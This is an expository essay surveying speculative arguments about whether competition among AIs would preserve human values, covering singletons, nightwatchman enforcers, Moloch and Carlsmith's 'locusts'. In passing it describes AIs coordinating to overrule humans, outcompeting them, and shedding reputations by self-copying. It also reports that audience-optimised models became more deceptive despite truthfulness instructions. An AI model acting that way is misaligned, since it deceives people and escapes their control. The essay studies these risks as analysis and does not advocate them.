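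Tivy also expects the branches of any large power to develop their own politics, even if they agree on ultimate values. Some disagreements need a practical test. To find out whether an industrial or an ecological economy works better, for example, people have to build both, and the two then compete for space and resources. Without an outside enemy, nothing forces the factions to cooperate. They sometimes go to war, and war destroys any value that does not help them survive and win.

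This describes human governments better than AIs. Officials defend their budgets partly because they care about their own careers, whereas a branch that cared only about the common goal would hand over its resources once it saw that another branch could use them better. The two branches might still disagree about the evidence, and Shen and colleagues found that copies of one model behaved differently when they had different roles. Some friction is therefore likely, though collapse isn't certain.

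Tivy finds further support in results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem, which suggest that no reasoning system can fully predict its own consequences. These results rule out some completely general methods of proof and prediction, but they do not show that every particular system must eventually lose its goals.

Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would be more stable without outsiders, since foreign powers have brought down many past governments. Such an institution could also have enough loyal AIs to watch everyone else. Both sides may be right. A singleton is harder to overthrow because it has no rivals, but for the same reason nobody punishes it for abandoning its original purpose. It might stay in power forever while insiders gradually replace that purpose.

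### Between one ruler and many

One entity would need zero-shot alignment to hold the whole universe to its aims, but even perfect alignment would not guarantee a single ruler. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a "defence-dominant" world, in which holding territory is much easier than taking it. If star systems remain this easy to defend even with the best possible technology, several powers could each control their own territory perfectly and never conquer one another. Each could keep the share it claimed at the start indefinitely, apart from trades and gifts.

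Even if full alignment is impossible, regions with different values might still share some rules. *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that two countries could build the same treaty into all their military and police AIs and inspect each other's systems to confirm it. Over interstellar distances, punishment comes too late to enforce such a deal. *A nightwatchman on every probe* gives the example of Earl on Earth, who makes a bargain with Andy in the Andromeda galaxy and learns two million years later that Andy has been cheating.

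Forethought's solution is to send an enforcer with the settlers on every probe. This superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, would remain the strongest power in the star system it reached. It would stop anyone from seizing other people's resources, endangering the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. It would also stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman. The inhabitants would otherwise govern themselves.

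Such a universe would have one basic law and many aims. The nightwatchmen would still need something close to zero-shot alignment, but only to a short code, which should be easier to preserve than a full set of values.

The nightwatchmen would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought imagines billions of galaxies with millions of star systems in each, or at least 10¹⁵ systems. For the expected number of failures across them to stay below one, each nightwatchman would need a lifetime risk of failure below one in a quadrillion. Identical nightwatchmen could all share one fault, but using many designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

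An entity might also choose to stay small. Hanson expects a future world government to be tempted to ban distant colonies, because they could escape its controls on population, competition and changing values. *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System* suggests a compromise in which machines collect energy and materials from other stars and send them home without founding settlements. Transport would waste some of the resources, and the equipment would be harder to defend than a settled system. The machines would also have to work unsupervised for very long periods, so their makers would still face an alignment problem, though a narrower one.

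Staying small is risky if others expand. Hanson notes that a civilisation that bans colonies would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that allowed them, though this might be a billion years away. Rivals from the same planet could appear much sooner. This risk weakens Millidge's suggestion that an AI would not send a probe it expected to diverge. If a stranger would otherwise take the galaxy, a successor that kept half of the AI's values could be well worth sending. How far an entity expands would then depend on its competitors as well as on how fast its copies drift.

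## Which future would serve human values better

Millidge closes the 2022 essay by asking which future people should want. The answer depends on how hard alignment ultimately is and on who is ahead at the start.

If alignment is easy, even across astronomical distances, and many powers compete from the beginning, Millidge expects every competitor to become a pure power-seeker. A power that spends resources on art or kindness has less left for winning, so the competitors have very little slack, or freedom from competitive pressure. Whichever one conquered the rest would probably create little that people value.

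Alignment could also be easy in a universe where humanity has no alien rivals and builds one well-aligned superintelligence with a decisive early lead. That AI could use everything within reach for human ends, and the gain could be vast.

If alignment is hard, human values will never fill much of the universe, because they will mutate into something alien as they spread. But Millidge assumes that power would then be hard to project over long distances too. Distant regions would have slack, so their inhabitants would not need to become pure power-seekers.

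Millidge calls the easy case "very high variance" because it could end in the best of these outcomes or the worst. Good alignment methods preserve the winner's aims, whatever they are. The hard case avoids both extremes, but Millidge leaves open how much people would value the aims that emerge as copies drift.

Some invented numbers show why that question matters. Suppose a universe run on human values is worth 100 and one run by a power-seeker is worth 0. If a well-aligned AI has a 20% chance of winning in the easy case, that case is worth 20 on average, so the hard case is better only if a universe run on drifted values is worth more than 20.

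People can influence who gets ahead, but not how hard alignment turns out to be. The essay's reasoning implies that they should want one well-aligned AI to be far ahead of all others. Pursuing that goal is dangerous because every developer can believe that its own AI is the well-aligned one.

### From Moloch to cooperation

By December 2025, Millidge had become more hopeful about competition. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), which opens a series Millidge calls highly speculative, contrasts futures in which one AI controls everything with futures in which many AIs reach some kind of balance. The keynote, which Millidge republished as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), repeats the essay's view that a single ruler has to be aligned, but differs on what happens when there are many AIs.

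The fear of competition in the essay resembles that in Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, is Alexander's name for the process by which competitors give up what they value to keep up with one another. He imagines rats on an island that has run short of food. Rats that give up art to spend more time foraging leave more descendants, and eventually no rat makes art. Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits, coordination and the need to please customers and voters restrain this process today, but that technology could weaken all four. His remedy is a superintelligence that shares human values and suppresses all competition.

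Millidge replies that fierce competition does not make everything alike. Plankton compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced the others. An organism that uses energy for one ability has less for the rest, and each new species creates niches for others. When a species becomes very common, others gain more by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

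Millidge accepts that plankton presumably have no values, so the argument also depends on the claim that human values themselves came from competition. Groups whose members help one another beat individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy works against large gaps in power. Cultures turned these drives into ideas such as duty and justice, which each generation taught and refined. Millidge expects a society of AIs to face similar problems and perhaps invent similar solutions. Today's language models already understand the human ideas well because they learned from people's writing about them.

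Human history shows that fierce competition can produce kindness, but it is only one case, and not a randomly chosen one. Only a species with values could ask where values come from, so people were bound to come from a lineage in which competition had produced some. The same process also produced wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive, an example Alexander uses.

### Six conditions

Millidge does not expect such values to evolve everywhere, and gives six conditions for them.

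Agents need roughly equal power so that a group can restrain any member who tries to dominate. AIs will not meet this condition if the most capable pull far enough ahead. But as Millidge points out, an AI can be stronger than any single rival without being stronger than all of them combined. An AI with 30% of all power could still lose to the other 70% acting together.

They also need to gain from dealing with one another. People want many things at different times, which gives them plenty to trade. Millidge worries that an AI that cared only about paperclips would have less to offer one that cared only about staplers. Even those two could gain by dividing up the work and avoiding a war, so AIs will probably meet this condition unless they want directly opposite things.

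Groups must be able to prevent defection and deception, and many human values help them do so. If AIs could inspect one another's thoughts well enough to make cheating impossible, values that guard against cheating would have no purpose. Millidge thinks this may not be a bad thing.

Memory and reputation matter because players often gain by cheating when nobody will meet them again. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5. If a victim never cooperates with a cheat again, cheating gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperating then does at least as well as cheating if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. Long-lived AIs with perfect records should meet this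 condition easily. But an AI that can copy, edit or merge itself might be able to shed a bad reputation.

Large-scale cooperation also takes a lot of communication. This should be easy for AIs in the same solar system, but it would be hard for AIs in different galaxies.

Finally, agents must have limited computing power. People follow rules such as "do not steal" because they cannot work out in every case whether stealing would benefit them. A sufficiently powerful AI might not need such rules. It would cooperate as long as it calculated that cooperating was in its interest, possibly for ever, but Millidge says it would not have values in the sense moral philosophers mean. It is hard to know whether AIs will meet this condition, because an AI's rivals may also become more capable and so harder to predict.

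AIs therefore seem more likely to cooperate with each other than to have human-like values. Some of the abilities that would help them cooperate would also remove the reasons people needed values.

A commenter on Millidge's keynote objected that a useful habit of cooperating isn't friendship, because real friends care about each other for their own sake. A child learns to ask its parents for lifts and stops when this no longer helps. People drop thousands of such habits without needing great intelligence, and an AI could drop cooperation just as easily once betrayal served it better. Evolution made people care about their friends this way, and training might do the same for AIs, but limited computing power alone would not.

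### The reversal on slack

In the essay, slack protects value because distant regions are free to pursue something other than power. In the keynote, however, Millidge says that slack mostly produces drift. Most changes to a well-adapted design make it worse, so agents without competitors would tend to lose fitness and develop strange aims that people would not value.

If the keynote is right, the essay's hard case loses its main comfort, because the inhabitants of isolated regions, who would have plenty of slack, would mostly drift towards worthless aims. A contest among many powers, which the essay treats as one of the worst starting points, would become more promising.

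Random change usually does reduce fitness, but that doesn't mean it reduces what people value, because the two are different. Alexander thinks art, philosophy and love can flourish now because resources are unusually plentiful. Both writers may be partly right. Competition may have given people the hearing and social instincts that make music possible, while slack gave them time to write symphonies.

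Another commenter agreed that slack does not reliably produce goodness but said that competition doesn't either, because no natural force does. In reply, someone defending the talk largely accepted this and claimed only that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution. They also conceded that cooperation among AIs might not include people.

### Would the cooperation include people?

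Other readers of the keynote doubted that the values would be recognisable. One argued that evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores with social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another pointed out that "affection" could mean anything from associating a companion with food to a full human friendship, so competition might favour some kind of affection but not the kind people care about. A third noted that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world of only corporations would be dead.

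People might also lose before cooperation could help them. Humans sometimes cooperate even when it does not benefit them, which makes them easy to exploit, and one commenter expected selfish, fast-copying AIs to outcompete them first. Of Millidge's conditions, equal power is the most worrying, because AIs could have roughly equal power among themselves while people had almost none. Another commenter observed that humanity's treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

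Some experiments support Millidge's claim that competition creates cooperation. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), self-copying programs could steal energy from one another, and evolution limited the stealing even when the programs mixed freely. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports contests among aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents based on language models. With equal starting numbers and no random errors, cooperation won most often for ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. However, the language models were trained on human writing, so some of this cooperation may have come from their training.

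Competition for an audience had a worse effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful.

A likely reason for the difference is that a program that steals has to operate among other programs that might steal, whereas an audience may not notice a lie or be able to punish it. People dealing with much cleverer AIs could easily be in the audience's position.

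### Can good values compete?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addressed the same problem in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025. Carlsmith expects human workers to be hopelessly uncompetitive with advanced AI, but he distinguishes the work from the values it serves. AIs could compete on behalf of people, just as a hired guard can protect children whose parents are not good fighters. This partly answers the fear that people will lose first, but only if the AIs are aligned with them.

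Good values might be at a disadvantage even then. Carlsmith thinks *Meditations on Moloch* does not adequately separate two problems. One is the kind found in an arms race, where both sides would prefer to spend less, so a deal could help both. Carlsmith is optimistic about many such deals, much as Millidge is. The other is a rival whose values make it stronger, and a deal cannot help if that rival wants nothing a deal could offer.

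Carlsmith's example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser might agree not to waste galaxies, because it wants to turn them into paperclips. Locusts might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and would have no reason to stop.

Even that small advantage could be decisive. If a careful civilisation left a thousand years before the locusts, and the locusts travelled 1% faster, they would overtake it about 101,000 years after it set out. Neither would have got much beyond the Milky Way by then, so the locusts would be first to reach every more distant galaxy. Their advantage would be smaller if both sides could already travel at close to the speed of light.

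Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to keep locust-like agents from arising or growing powerful. Such control could turn into tyranny or stagnation. A commenter thought control was less necessary, estimating a chance of perhaps 80% that defence beats attack in space, so that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith also allows that a locust world might contain some value, since locusts would need great intelligence and consciousness might come with it. But Carlsmith trusts cooperation less than Millidge does, because people are often not kind to the weak.

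The 2022 post *Will Values and Competition Decouple?* argues that alignment itself creates a further disadvantage. An agent with almost any aim can compete ruthlessly now and pursue that aim later, but only if its successors still share it. Ensuring this takes effort, which agents that are content for any successor to flourish can skip, allowing them to grow faster.

Suppose careless agents double in number each generation, while careful ones multiply by only 1.8 because they spend time checking their successors. If the two groups start at equal size, careful agents will make up only about half a percent of the total after 50 generations.

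On this account, hard alignment keeps competition going, whereas in Millidge's essay it leads to slack. Both could happen, with slack in settled regions that are easy to defend while agents at the frontier race for unclaimed galaxies. One speculation in the post is that carelessness is most advantageous where unclaimed resources are plentiful.

A commenter replied that checking successors would take almost no effort once AIs had worked out how to align them. The post's author answered that aligning each new kind of mind might require new ideas, so the effort might always be needed. The author puts the chance that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely at more than 30%.

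Paperclip maximisers would also do badly in such a world, because they insist on successors that share their exact goals. The post's author guesses that a future run by the AIs that emerged would be about 10% as good as one where humans stayed in control. If the drifted values in Millidge's hard case are worth about the same, the easy case is better whenever a well-aligned AI has more than a 10% chance of winning it.

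### What people could do

Millidge admits to having no good answers for a world of many AIs, but makes some suggestions. One is to align as many AIs as possible, as well as possible. Somebody will probably build a paperclip maximiser anyway, but the other AIs would then have a strong reason to band together and stop it. Different people can also give their AIs different values, as long as the values overlap enough on what matters to humans.

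How much overlap is needed depends on how the AIs make decisions. Suppose that each of ten AIs independently has a 90% chance of caring about human survival. The chance that all ten care is 35%, but the chance that at least six do is 99.8%. A majority may be enough if the AIs have similar power. The assumption of independence is weak, though, because developers use similar methods and data, so most of their AIs could end up with the same fault.

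A coalition able to stop a paperclip maximiser could also overrule people. One commenter expected AIs to coordinate so well that they would look like a single agent to humans, much as humans do to a wild animal. The coalition's shared values would therefore have to include concern for people from the start.

Millidge also suggests bringing people into the AIs' society through brain-computer interfaces, which might let them exchange thoughts directly instead of through slow language. One commenter, who had concluded that people would already be dead in such worlds, was surprised to see this at the end of the talk. Another commenter thought people could flourish as willing members of super-minds, preferably by belonging to many overlapping groups instead of one strict hierarchy.

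In a footnote, Millidge warns that brain-computer interfaces could let governments or corporations monitor and perhaps edit people's thoughts, and that competition would probably push them to do so. Interfaces that gave people a voice among AIs could also let AIs change what people want.

*Will Values and Competition Decouple?* proposes building "good successors", AIs whose own flourishing people would consider valuable even if they did not serve human aims. Accurate emulations of human brains would qualify, though the author doubts that anyone will build them before human-level AI arrives. The alternative is to find out which features of human or mammal minds matter morally and copy them. The future could then have value even if the successors did not stay loyal, but competition could still change their descendants, and people alive today may not accept being replaced.
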